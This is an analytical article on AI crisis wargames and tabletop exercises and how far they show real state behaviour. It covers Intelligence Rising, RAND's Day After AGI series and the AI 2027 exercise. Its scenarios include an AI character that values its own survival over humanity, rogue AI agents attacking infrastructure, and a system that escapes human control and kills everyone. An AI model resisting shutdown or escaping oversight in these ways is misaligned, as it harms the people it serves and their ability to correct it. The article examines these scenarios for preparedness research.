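# AI crisis wargames and tabletop exercises as evidence about how states behave

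## What AI crisis exercises are and what they might show

An AI crisis exercise is a structured role-play in which people take the parts of governments, companies or individual officials and respond to an imagined event involving advanced AI. The event may be a cyberattack by software that nobody controls, or news that a rival country is close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Researchers, think tanks and officials have run such exercises since 2017, mostly about the United States and China. Some are tabletop exercises, which are facilitated discussions that usually last a few hours. Others are wargames, which simulate a conflict or crisis and let the players' decisions change what happens next. A wargame need not involve fighting, and organisers use the two terms loosely.

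In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes an exercise he took part in, run by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. About a dozen people played roles that included the President of the United States, his chief of staff and the entire AI safety community. Adler played the AI. He began by rolling dice to determine his character's values, because the organisers believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. He rolled a character that would choose its own survival over doing right by humanity if it ever had to choose between them. Each half-hour round represented a few months, and the AI grew more capable with each round.

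Researchers turn to games partly because there are few real AI crises to study. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, reported on one that had already occurred between the two nuclear powers, but a case or two is a poor basis for saying how states usually behave. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, take from the policy scholar Edward Parson a checklist of when role-play is useful. Outcomes should depend on how several parties react to one another, the options open to them should be unclear, and many complex organisations may have to work together. From the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong they add that large changes should be expected and that the decision makers should be in conflict. A contest over AI between two great powers meets all five conditions. That is a good reason to distrust simpler methods, but it does not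 show that role-play is reliable.

### How an exercise runs

Organisers start with a scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one that RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, used in four runs starting in spring 2025. A run is one group playing the exercise once. The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The facilitator leads the session and plays the National Security Advisor. In the opening briefing, the players learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, that similar attacks are under way around the world, and that the government is struggling to work out who is responsible. They question the briefer, debate what to do and settle on advice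 for the president.

The second turn is set a week later. The players learn that AI agents under nobody's control carried out the attack and have begun taking over factories. They give advice again and review what they recommended the first time. The organisers decided beforehand that the AI agents would be responsible for the attack, so this stays the same whatever the group recommends in the first turn. The session lasts two hours and requires no preparation.

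Other exercises give the players more control over the story. In the games Avin and colleagues ran, each session had four to eight turns, and each turn represented a year or two. The players negotiated, then chose secret actions, then public ones, and the facilitator opened the next turn with a "world update" describing the results. Players could start research projects, poach a rival's engineers, spy, regulate or break up a company. The organisers asked players to be realistic but to leave some room for surprise by choosing, about one time in ten, an action they thought only 10% likely.

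Someone has to decide what the players' actions achieve, which gamers call adjudication. In the early, free-form games, this depended heavily on the facilitator's understanding of how the world works, sometimes with help from a random number generator. The *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, is a local run of the game that Adler played. Its facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. Written rules make adjudication depend less on one person's judgment. Avin's team later built a version in which each organisation has a limited stock of AI talent, assigns some of it to a project, and rolls one die for each unit assigned.

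A discussion, or debrief, follows the play. In Avin's games, the facilitator reveals whatever was still secret, and the players say what surprised them and which rulings they think were wrong. This checks the facilitator as much as it teaches the players. In RAND's exercises, notetakers keep the record, and analysts compare their notes across runs. That record consists mainly of arguments and recommendations, with no score or winner.

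### Four activities that share a name

People call at least four different activities "games", and the evidence they produce differs a good deal.

Discussion exercises are the lightest type. Robot Insurgency is one, and RAND has used the same two-turn format for other emergencies. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) presented players with a $200 billion Chinese programme to reach AGI within a year, and then with an American company claiming to have already reached it. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) used the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) took the format to Germany, the Netherlands and France, where officials faced criminals exploiting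 an AI model that their own government had backed. Other organisers run similar exercises. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote scenarios about incidents in AI-enabled systems for its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

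In a role-play with rules, several teams pursue opposed goals, and the consequences of each turn carry over to the next. The best-known example is Intelligence Rising, which grew out of Avin's early games. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes people playing it around a table with cards and dice, typically in four teams, for four to five hours. Games differ in how much their rules determine. *Shall We Play a Game?*, by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, applies the word "wargame" to games ranging from chess, where the rules determine the result of every move, to open-ended games in which players describe their moves in ordinary language and an adjudicator proposes what happens.

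In an experimental wargame, researchers run the same game many times and vary one feature to measure its effect. Robot Insurgency could be adapted for this. In the first turn, researchers might tell a random half of the groups that China was the likely attacker, then compare how many groups in each half recommended mobilising. RAND's four runs were not set up for that kind of comparison. The team made small changes to the scenario as it went along, and the mix of players varied. Nine of the twelve players in the third run were junior analysts, while all eleven in the fourth were current or former government officials. With both the scenario and the players changing, the team could not have identified the cause of any difference between those two groups' decisions.

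Unlike the other methods, game theory involves no human participants. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace of AI development and an accelerated pace that neglects risk. Exactly one country reaches AGI first and receives a payoff *A*, while the other receives *B*.

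A simplified version with invented numbers shows how such a model works. Let the value of winning, *A*, be 10 and the value of losing, *B*, be 4. Suppose that a country accelerating alone always wins, that each country has an even chance if both move at the same speed, and that the added danger of building AGI in a hurry lowers both countries' payoffs by *C* = 2. If both hold back, each expects 7. If one accelerates, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both accelerate, each expects 5. Accelerating is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, but both countries end up worse off than if both had held back, which is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If *C* rises to 4, a country that accelerates alone gets only 6, less than the 7 it expects from mutual restraint, so mutual restraint can be stable. Mutual acceleration can be stable too, because a country that slows down alone drops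 from 3 to 0. In general, restraint is stable in this version when *C* is larger than (*A* − *B*)/2.

Changing one number reversed the advice, and published models diverge in the same way. Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to favour acceleration until countries can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the race as a series of interactions, which is yet another assumption. If the algebra is right, such models disagree because their builders made different assumptions. They are useful for seeing what follows from a belief about the stakes, but they contain no observations of anyone's behaviour.

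### What a game is for

Elizabeth Bartels, who has designed and studied games at RAND, sorts policy games by purpose. Organisers use some games to explore a system when they don't yet know how the parts of a problem fit together, and they map the problem from the players' arguments. They use others to compare conditions and see whether decisions change with the circumstances. A third kind is for finding new options, and a fourth is for evaluating actions by having players try to break an existing plan.

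Most AI exercises so far are mainly exploration, with some searching for options. Smith and colleagues say they chose gaming because the important factors in an AGI crisis are still poorly understood, and they wanted a list of the issues, capabilities and plans that players found they needed. In War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, Bartels warns officials who commission games that broad questions tend to generate topics for later analysis, while focused ones more often generate specific hypotheses. So even a focused game leaves the sponsor with something to test. Forecasting what a government will do is not among the four purposes.

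### Three claims a result might support

Suppose that in one run the American team blames China for a cyberattack and orders a strike on a Chinese data centre. The weakest conclusion we could draw is that this could happen. One run is nearly enough to support that, since informed people started from a believable briefing and ordered a strike. It isn't quite enough because the facilitator had to allow the strike, and one who knew more about air defences or military law might have refused.

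A stronger claim is that players of a certain kind tend to act this way, for instance that former American officials usually retaliate before they know who attacked them. Supporting it takes many runs with different groups, and a count of the runs in which nobody struck. Twelve people who have talked one another into a single decision count as one observation. A few runs can mislead, because if groups like this one ordered a strike half the time, four runs would still all end in a strike one time in sixteen. To say *why* they strike, researchers also need a comparison group.

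Whether a game shows how real states would act depends on its external validity, which is how far its results hold for real decisions. The players must resemble the people who would decide, or differ from them only in ways that don't matter. A short session with no real deaths and no election to lose must lead to the same choices as a real crisis, and the real crisis must look something like the scripted one. More runs do not help with any of this. A thousand runs of an unrealistic game would measure the players' habits very precisely without giving any better evidence of how an actual cabinet would act. Researchers at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford with its own wargaming programme, think wargames cannot predict what will happen in a crisis but can show how and why an outcome came about, and that analysts should look for patterns across many games.

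The main AI exercises differ in ways that matter for all three claims, especially in who takes part. The count for Intelligence Rising covers the games that *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) drew on. The RAND rows cover only part of a longer series. Rich Girven of RAND put the series at 52 runs of nine scenarios after its first year, and RAND now reports hundreds on its page *"Day After" AGI Games*.

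| Exercise | Organiser | Players | Sides represented | Runs | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | People with varied knowledge of AI and geopolitics | US and Chinese governments; technology companies | 43 over four years | Train AI developers and policy professionals; explore possible futures |
| Robot Insurgency | RAND | 50 current and former US officials and analysts | US government | 4 | Identify issues, capabilities and plans for a crisis |
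| Two Moonshots | RAND | Policymakers and other specialists | US government | 6 | Prepare the United States for AGI developments |
| Viral Uplift | RAND | 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts | US government | 10 | Prepare for AI-made biological threats |
| European cyber misuse exercises | RAND Europe, UK AI Security Institute, Mila | 15 to 20 senior officials per run | One national cabinet per run | 3 | Help officials engage with emerging AI risks |
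| AI 2027 exercise | AI Futures Project; local groups | About a dozen in Adler's run | US government, China, an AI company, the public, the AIs | About 25 by April 2025, more since | Play out the most plausible course of events |
| JCDC AI exercises | CISA | Officials, companies, international participants | Government and industry | At least 2 | Improve information sharing and incident response |

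Only Intelligence Rising and the AI 2027 exercise have someone playing China. In the RAND exercises, a group can recommend working with China, but no player can accept, refuse or cheat on China's behalf.

The people who run these exercises hold four competing views of their value. The designers of Intelligence Rising believe that patterns recurring across dozens of games reveal something about how real AI races will go. RAND's researchers see their exercises as a way to prepare governments and say they are not predictions. The AI Futures Project uses games to help write forecasts, because it thinks a group of people pursuing their own goals will come up with turns of events that a lone author would miss. Researchers who run experimental wargames hold that a game counts as evidence about behaviour once many groups have played it under deliberately varied conditions.

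## The view that repeated games reveal how AI races go

A single run of a game can end badly because of one reckless player or an unlucky roll of the dice. When dozens of groups play and most of them get into the same trouble, the cause is probably something the games have in common, since the players and dice rolls were different each time. The designers of Intelligence Rising think much of the cause is the situation, in which a few powerful states and companies have little trust in each other and there is an enormous prize for reaching advanced AI first. Real governments and AI companies are in roughly that situation, so the designers expect some of the same trouble outside the game.

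The rules, the three people who ran the sessions and the kind of person who played also stayed the same. To the extent that these explain the pattern, it is weaker evidence about how real states behave.

### How Intelligence Rising works

The game *Intelligence Rising* grew out of a three-person role-play that Shahar Avin joined in Oxford in 2017, "which did not end well", according to the game's page from CSER, the Cambridge research centre where he works. For the next two years, his team ran free-form games in which players chose their own roles. The scenarios varied so much that Avin and his colleagues struggled to identify patterns. In 2019 they began adding written rules, which made runs easier to compare.

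The structured game has four teams, usually of two or three people each. Two play the governments of the United States and China. The other two play technology companies, typically Alphabet or Microsoft on the American side and Tencent or Baidu on the Chinese side. Each team has separate scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence and persuasion), cyber power (hacking and defending against it) and budget. It also has a stock of AI talent, which represents researchers, data and computing power. All four teams share a score for global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10.

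A turn represents two years and takes about half an hour. Teams negotiate, as in the free-form games, and then each chooses two policy actions, at least one of which must be public. An action can be almost anything the players can describe, such as signing a treaty, bribing a rival's engineers or blockading Taiwan. The limit of two makes attention scarce, since a US team that uses both to try to win the next election has none left for AI that turn. Every team commits to its actions before it knows what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves all the actions together by rolling six-sided dice. A 5 or 6 is a success, so a team that rolls three dice gets at least one success about 70% of the time.

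Alongside its policy actions, each team must assign all its AI talent every turn, either to basic research that unlocks new technologies or to products and capabilities based on technologies already unlocked. It can keep this allocation secret. The technology tree has two lanes. One covers language and modelling the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. In the first level of the language lane, a general language model can lead to a text-completion product worth a point of budget, or to automated propaganda worth a point of soft power. New applications also create "concerns", the game's term for harmful side effects, which reduce global stability if nobody deals with them.

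The fourth and highest level of the tree is radically transformative AI, whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. One form is AGI, which in this game means a system that pursues goals of its own accord. The other is "comprehensive AI services", a broad collection of specialised systems with no single agent in charge.

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the introductory slides for Intelligence Rising players, lists two ways to win. A team wins if one of its four scores stays 3 higher than the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops radically transformative AI. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if anyone develops radically transformative AI without sufficient safety measures. The designers describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, though no rule requires one team's gain to be another's loss.

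Two further mechanics strongly affect cooperation. When teams sign a treaty on AI, the facilitator can run a defection check, asking each party in secret whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is harder if the parties put a lot of effort into verifying compliance. At the end of the game, each team that deploys radically transformative AI rolls dice to find out whether its system is safe, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. If each system has, say, an 80% chance of being safe, the world's chance of survival is 80% with one deployment, 64% with two, and about 51% with three, even though no team has become more careless.

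The facilitator still has to improvise a lot. For instance, if the US government tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress, or a contest of soft power to represent the company's lawyers. Facilitators also differed in how they judged the safety of an advanced system.

### Who played, and who remembers it

Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher facilitated 43 runs between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. The core rules didn't change significantly in that time. The team later added a "policy tree" of governance options, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded the runs that used it from their study.

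Five of the runs, with 20 to 60 people each, took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, whose members are unusually concerned about AI risk. Existing groups arranged the other 38, usually with 8 to 12 players. Think tanks and other non-governmental organisations arranged seven of these, university courses another seven, and AI companies four. Training courses and student or academic groups arranged most of the rest, and insurance companies arranged two. Almost half of the runs were in the United Kingdom, seven were in the United States, and none were in China.

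The players knew more about AI than most people do. In at least 39 runs, some of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The study's list of client types has no category for governments, though officials have since played. In *Science 2030*, Brammer, Vora and colleagues mention people from governments among more than 250 participants to date.

The evidence for what happened in these runs comes mostly from the memories of the three facilitators. After each session, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing the early, middle, late and final stages. The form also asked how prominent each of eleven themes was, including international agreements, military threats and espionage. The facilitators completed forms for only 17 of the 43 runs. They also wrote reports to clients for about a quarter of the runs, which may have filled some of the gaps.

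To turn these memories into findings, the team brought in Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the runs. He gave each facilitator a refresher document based only on that person's own forms. Each then separately listed answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know, which storylines and behaviours recurred, and how the facilitator's own views had changed. Saeri then led a final session in which the three facilitators grouped all their answers on a virtual board and discussed them.

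Writing the lists separately was better than recalling the games together, because it stopped the most confident facilitator from setting the agenda. A pattern that all three listed is also more credible than one that only a single facilitator noticed. But the three had been sharing lessons for years and had run ten of the sessions in pairs or as a trio, so their lists were not fully independent. A dramatic collapse in the last ten minutes is also easier to remember three years later than a dull afternoon in which an agreement held. The forms could have provided a check on this, since they included ratings of the presence of agreements and military threats in each run, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues publish no tally from them.

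### How the races went

For the most part, the frequencies in the study are words like "often" and "common".

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| States raced through companies they backed or funded | Most runs |
| States raced each other directly | A large minority |
| The runner-up attacked to stop the leader | "Quite a few" |
| Someone used nuclear weapons | "A few" |
| States agreed to slow down or develop the most advanced AI jointly | "Few" |
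| A party to such an agreement defected | "Common" |
| More than one team reached radically transformative AI on the last turn | Often |
| A team delayed deploying it over imminent safety concerns | Never |

Under the rules, the companies are separate teams, free to ally with anyone, but the players for the Chinese government and the Chinese company spent most of their turns at the same table, planning together without being told to. The American teams also formed a bloc, but with more friction. US government players used the early turns to court the American companies, which often wanted something in return, such as light regulation. American companies also went behind their government's back far more often than Chinese ones. Towards the end, China often nationalised its company, while the United States more often settled for a public-private partnership, which tended to leave the company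 with the final say on deployment.

The blocs are among the better evidence that repeated runs can reveal something, because players formed them without being instructed to. They most likely came from what players already believed about how Chinese and American companies relate to their governments. That belief may well be right, but if it produced the blocs, the runs show what follows from it more than they test it.

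Once two blocs had formed, the race became dangerous when one of them was about to win. In quite a few runs the second-place bloc attacked, often with a cyber operation to stop or steal the leader's research. Theft of research secrets or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) was one of the most common events in the game. Late in a run, it was surprisingly common for one bloc to lead in AI research while the other led in cyber power, so the bloc that was behind in research could steal it. A successful theft on the last turn might suddenly leave both blocs able to deploy.

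Sometimes the attack was military. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a state losing the race will feel justified in attacking because nothing guarantees its survival as an independent power once a hostile rival has radically transformative AI. Simple models of the race, in which each country can only speed up or hold back, leave this option out. Role-play has an advantage over them here because players can do anything they can think of.

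The fighting never helped, because it destroyed data centres and safety research, killed or scattered researchers, and gave everyone a reason to deploy in a hurry. Building up hard power was still less destabilising than building up cyber power. The facilitators suggest this could be because rivals can see an army grow, while a team can accumulate cyber power in secret.

Taiwan came up often, since its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. In around a third of the most recent runs, competition for computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards the island, which led to an invasion and the seizure of chip factories. This set the American companies back considerably but didn't end the race. Mostly, it made the two sides more hostile and slowed AI development somewhat.

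When players portrayed the American and Chinese leaders more realistically, in the facilitators' judgement, races often led to talks near the end. Little time was left by then, and the talks usually failed to produce terms that both states could accept. When the two sides did sign something in haste, one of them often broke it, and the run ended in cyberattacks or war. In the few runs with an agreement to slow down or develop radically transformative AI jointly, the secret check usually found at least one defector, typically a team with a lot of AI talent. In most runs, players also said one thing in public and did another in private. In one example from the study, Microsoft signed a treaty not to push AI capabilities ahead of safety research, then secretly pushed them ahead anyway.

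In almost every run, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the choice of waiting, and no team ever chose to delay because of imminent safety concerns. If every team declined in 40 independent runs, the underlying rate of delay would probably be below about 7%, since a higher rate would produce 40 refusals in a row less than 5% of the time. The runs were not fully independent, so the true upper bound is higher.

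The result is hard to dismiss because many of the players came from backgrounds where people worry about AI safety, and in almost every run at least one team championed it. They deployed anyway, though a sceptic might have expected them to be unrealistically cautious. Company players who had spent hours telling both governments how dangerous the technology was put off safety research until the end, or tried to get someone else to pay for it. Real executives, with shareholders and rivals, might find it even harder to wait. However, the game itself also encourages deployment, because nobody really dies, the session is nearly over, most people want to see how the story ends, and the victory conditions favour it.

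### What went with the better endings

Good endings were possible, and were most likely when players recognised early how large the problem was, built trust over several turns and eventually signed a treaty with rigorous verification. Some groups paused AI development before reaching the top of the technology tree, which gave them time to check that their systems were safe. The facilitators found that pausing often led to better outcomes, though they call it "perhaps less realistic". Players agreed to these pauses several turns before the end, when nobody was yet in a position to win, whereas the teams that never delayed deployment would have had to give up a victory within reach.

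The earlier version of the game had produced similar results. Avin and colleagues reported that cooperation on safety, together with some limits on destabilising uses of AI, was often necessary for everyone to do well. Agreements were easier to reach if talks began early, if players were already inclined to cooperate, or if they could see a common threat, such as an unsafe technology nearing completion. They also reported that in almost all games players kept pursuing more advanced AI with everything they could spare, even after earlier advances had proved risky. So two of the main patterns, the benefit of early cooperation and the refusal to stop, appeared before the designers wrote the current victory conditions. This gives the patterns some support, although the same people designed and facilitated both versions.

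Whether early trust caused the good endings is harder to tell, because nobody assigned some groups to build trust and others not to. A group that starts talking about verification in the second turn probably contains cautious, cooperative people who would have done better anyway. The rules also make cheating harder when players invest in verification, so part of this finding follows from the rules. Even with an unbroken treaty, the ending typically still depended on a dice roll for safety.

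Running the game made its facilitators, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher, considerably more worried that a race could lead directly to war. They also came to think that a good outcome often requires whichever side wins to guarantee the other's autonomy, letting it keep its own system of government. They are committed to Western values, but they grew more accepting of China winning the race with such a guarantee in place, since that would still be much better than a catastrophe. Their players, mostly Europeans and Americans, portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, which partly explains the facilitators' view.

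They admit that such a guarantee would be extremely hard to write. The winner would have to stay bound by it after becoming far stronger than everyone else, and inspectors would need access to each country's most sensitive technology.

### Why the designers trust the patterns, and what they concede

Their confidence comes partly from the use of role-play. Avin and colleagues argue that no single expert, however knowledgeable about each rival, can think through how several rivals will react to one another. They cite research in which groups acting out a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than individuals who only tried to imagine themselves in the decision-makers' place.

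Gruetzemacher and colleagues also answer the objection that four teams are far too few to represent the world. In the free-form years they tried adding others, but players who could neither build advanced AI nor directly govern those who did had few useful moves and rarely changed the outcome. They conclude that a small number of teams is tolerable because power over AI is concentrated among a few actors. They still think someone should run a much larger wargame with more actors.

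When the designers built the technology tree in 2019 and 2020, they made AI progress faster than they expected it to be, partly to shock the players and partly to keep the politics of the scenario familiar. Real progress then came closer to the game than to their own forecasts. This supports their model of the technology, but it doesn't show whether the players behaved like governments. The game was less accurate about who would lead, because its companies are all giants, while much of the innovation came from smaller firms such as OpenAI and Mistral.

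Gruetzemacher and colleagues are frank about the weaknesses of the study:

- The three facilitators co-designed the game, ran it, supplied the data and wrote the paper, so their views could shape the result at every stage. They are also similar in age, gender and academic affiliation.
- They ran their sessions somewhat differently, which makes the runs harder to compare, and they learned from one another, which makes their accounts less independent.
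- The players were mostly young, well-educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. They were more comfortable playing Western actors than Chinese ones, and confidence did not guarantee an accurate portrayal.
- Even American players struggled to switch from a president of one party to a president of the other.

Dice decide a US election every second turn, and a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted agreements the previous team had made. Gruetzemacher told Axios in March 2025 that race conditions are "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". But the size of the disruption depended on how players portrayed the new president, which varied widely. The study treats this variation as a sign of real uncertainty about how such a president would behave, but it could equally mean that the players didn't know how to play the part.

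A more basic limitation is that the team built Intelligence Rising mainly to teach. One aim that CSER lists is to make radically transformative AI feel more plausible to policy staff and students. A designer who wants players to feel the danger of a race has good reason to write rules under which races go wrong. The study describes one case in which the designers did this. They set the game up so that companies would race ahead and create problems for governments unless the governments took the initiative. Their later observation that governments mostly react too late therefore partly reflects the rules they wrote.

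A session in Paris shows why the patterns are appealing and why they are hard to interpret. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a run that Gruetzemacher facilitated for 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. It is not one of the 43, whose only French session was for an insurance company in 2020. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and Gruetzemacher told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Research breakthroughs then made human-level AI possible by 2027, and no team spent anything on safety research in that turn.

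He warned them that if they stayed on this course and managed to avoid a war, an AI catastrophe was only a matter of time, and that their best hope was to work together. They kept racing, and eventually one team deployed a powerful system without being sure it was safe. The system improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity with nanotechnology.

A new group that included former officials neglected safety, failed to cooperate and deployed despite doubts, as many groups had before, even though the facilitator had warned them. If the earlier patterns had come only from students and AI safety enthusiasts, this group had a fair chance of breaking them. But the session can't separate the players' choices from the facilitator's judgement. The players chose the export ban and the deployment, while Gruetzemacher decided how the ban affected the risk of invasion. As TIME points out,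 the rules also include the premise that advanced AI will arrive soon and is probably dangerous. Gruetzemacher told the magazine that he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong".

Serving officials have tried something similar. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he started a planning process to prepare for AGI, in which officials from several departments met in the White House Situation Room and played possible American and Chinese moves against each other. These officials were much closer to the real decisions than any group in the study, but the details are classified, and Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended.

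Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like teams in other parts of the world to design and run their own games about the future of AI and compare results. The case for a real pattern would be much stronger if a game with different rules, written and facilitated by people who don't share the designers' views, also produced failed late negotiations and leaders who refused to wait. Google DeepMind has since helped create a new game, Science 2030, but it doesn't provide that test, because Avin is one of the four people who wrote about its design and the game is about how AI may change scientific research.

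## The view that exercises prepare governments and do not predict

RAND's researchers expect less from a game than the designers of Intelligence Rising do. They put officials and analysts through an imagined crisis so that they notice, before a real one, which questions they can't answer, which tools they lack and which plans nobody has written. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". If that is the aim, the players need not behave as a real cabinet would, as long as the gaps they find are real.

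### An argument inside RAND

The dispute over what such games are worth is much older than AI exercises. *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991) republished an argument from 1964, carried on through RAND's internal mail, about the crisis games RAND used to study confrontations between the United States and the Soviet Union. RAND researchers wrote in a memorandum that year that these games could help military planners anticipate what decision-makers would need in a crisis. Jones was one of the main people behind the games, and Levine, the critic in the exchange, had taken part in at least one.

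The Cold War suited crisis games. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a blog post about the exchange, explains that two adversaries mattered far more than any other state, so the organisers could make up everyone else's moves. The stakes were high and time was short, so the top leaders would make the decisions. Nuclear weapons were also new enough that earlier wars offered little guidance. Most of this also applies to a contest over AI between the United States and China, except that private companies now hold much of the technology.

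Levine worried that players who spend hours in one scenario may come to think it probable and overlook the scenarios nobody played. He also complained of "ersatz history" and "ersatz people", because the story departs from real events and the players are not the individuals they portray. He therefore doubted that games would produce even hypotheses worth having. Finally, he warned that if someone reports a game in words that could pass for a confirmed policy conclusion, "there is a substantial chance that it will be so ...".

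Jones answered the point about history by proposing that scenarios start from today's newspapers and add only tomorrow's equipment. His examples were the conflicts between Arabs and Israelis and between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, which had gone on for years and would probably still be going on in 1970. He thought such scenarios were an imperfect way to decide what weapons to build, but better than refighting the last war, and he had less confidence in any other method he knew.

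Thomas Schelling, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, defended games on different grounds. He defined a game as having at least two separate centres of decision, none of which knows everything about the others' plans, information or choices. Teams separated in this way can misread each other, bluff, bargain and make threats that the other side does not understand. One person thinking alone cannot produce a real misunderstanding, and neither can a team whose members share everything they know.

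Schelling also pointed out that a game can test how obvious something is. Someone who hides a face in a picture cannot judge how hard it is to find, because they put it there, so they have to show the picture to somebody else. Likewise, a planner who has written a warning to Moscow needs a reader who does not already know what the warning means.

These replies show that games can be used to find things out, but they don't answer Levine's complaint about readers. If a Soviet team misreads an American signal, the planner learns that the signal can be misread, but not how often the real Soviet leadership would misread it. A dramatic game makes it easy to forget this difference.

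### What Parson thought a game could teach

Edward Parson, whose role-play checklist Avin's team borrowed, reached a similar position by considering what people want from games. In *What Can You Learn from a Game?* (1996), he thought complex games were poorly suited to experiments because researchers can rarely repeat them under controlled conditions, though simple negotiation exercises might do better.

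He was also doubtful about using a game to teach decision-makers what a problem is really like. For that to work, the rules must contain insights that are true, important and lasting, and that matter more in practice than whatever officials understand better than the designers. This is a demanding standard for Intelligence Rising, whose designers built it mainly to teach.

Parson thought most of the value of games so far had come from prompting creativity and fresh insight. Games used this way put players on an equal footing with the designers, because players are free to say that the scenario is wrong. He considered a critical debrief essential because it lets players test what happened against their own experience. He also saw promise in using games to combine technical knowledge with political and economic knowledge, though few people had tried it.

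Smith and colleagues cite Parson's chapter when they explain why they chose gaming for AGI. They mixed AI specialists with policymakers who had no technical background, which is close to the combination of knowledge Parson had in mind. They also claim about as little for the method as Schwabe (1994), who wrote in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming* that gaming is not a way of solving problems and that a good game produces "increased understanding".

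### How a discussion becomes a list

RAND calls its AI series Day After AGI, after a format its researchers had earlier used for nuclear proliferation. Each run has 10 to 16 players. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months ahead, and players assume that politics, alliances and known weaknesses in computer systems are much as they are now unless the briefing says otherwise. This is nearly Jones's method, and it keeps the scenario familiar, but it could mislead if AI changes politics as quickly as it changes equipment.

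The format also avoids part of Levine's objection about ersatz people. A player in the role of Secretary of State, for example, speaks for the State Department's interests but does not have to imitate any actual Secretary. The players also discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have proposed, so they don't have to start from scratch.

Designers choose the crisis in an exercise. DeWeerd, who had worked on RAND's crisis games with Jones, complained in *A Contextual Approach to Scenario Construction* (1974) that designers often start from the crisis they want and then fill in the background. Smith and colleagues did something like this when they built Robot Insurgency around a loss of control over AI. They say it is unclear how that might happen, but that the possible harm is large enough to justify studying it. That is a reasonable way to pick an emergency to rehearse, but it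 means the runs can't be used to estimate how likely the emergency is.

The notetakers write down the capabilities and plans that players ask for, and those that the discussion seems to imply are needed. Analysts then sort the material into three groups: the judgements that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wanted, and the "playbooks", or plans that a government should write and test beforehand. In some runs the players also work backwards from the disaster to what someone could have done to prevent it.

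The account of Robot Insurgency often gives the number of groups that raised a point.

| What players raised | Runs, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| The right response depends on who carried out the attack | 4 |
| The government needs a way to shut down infected machines selectively | 4 |
| Fighting a rogue AI requires other countries' help, including China's | 4 |
| The United States should counterattack the rogue AI | 4 |
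| Officials need to plan for the public's reaction | 2 |
| Built-in shutdown switches raise security and civil rights concerns | 2 |
| A rogue AI has probably compromised ordinary communications | 1 |

The last row is an example of Schelling's hidden face. In the second turn, all four groups recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Only one group is recorded as pointing out that AI agents spreading through the world's networks would probably have got into the telephones and email that everyone planned to use.

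A planner can use a weakness that only one group in four spots, though a forecaster could conclude little from that result. The weakness exists however many groups spot it, and engineers can check it afterwards regardless of who played. This is the best argument for the preparedness view, because the game only has to bring a problem to someone's attention, and other methods can then prove it.

The lists have their own weakness, which is that players could make requests without giving anything up. Rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure, and a detailed response plan stood out as priorities in Robot Insurgency, but no player had to choose between them. Some requests may also be impossible to meet. Players wanted a way to strike back at the rogue AI, with ideas ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but their interest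 in such a tool is not evidence that it would work.

It is also uncertain how much the role-play adds. A dozen specialists with the same briefing and two hours to talk might have written much the same list without playing the National Security Council. The importance of knowing who launched an attack is clear without a game. People are more likely to overlook the problem of compromised communications until they try to carry out a plan, but four runs without a comparison group cannot show whether the role-play was needed to reveal it.

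### What the players said about China

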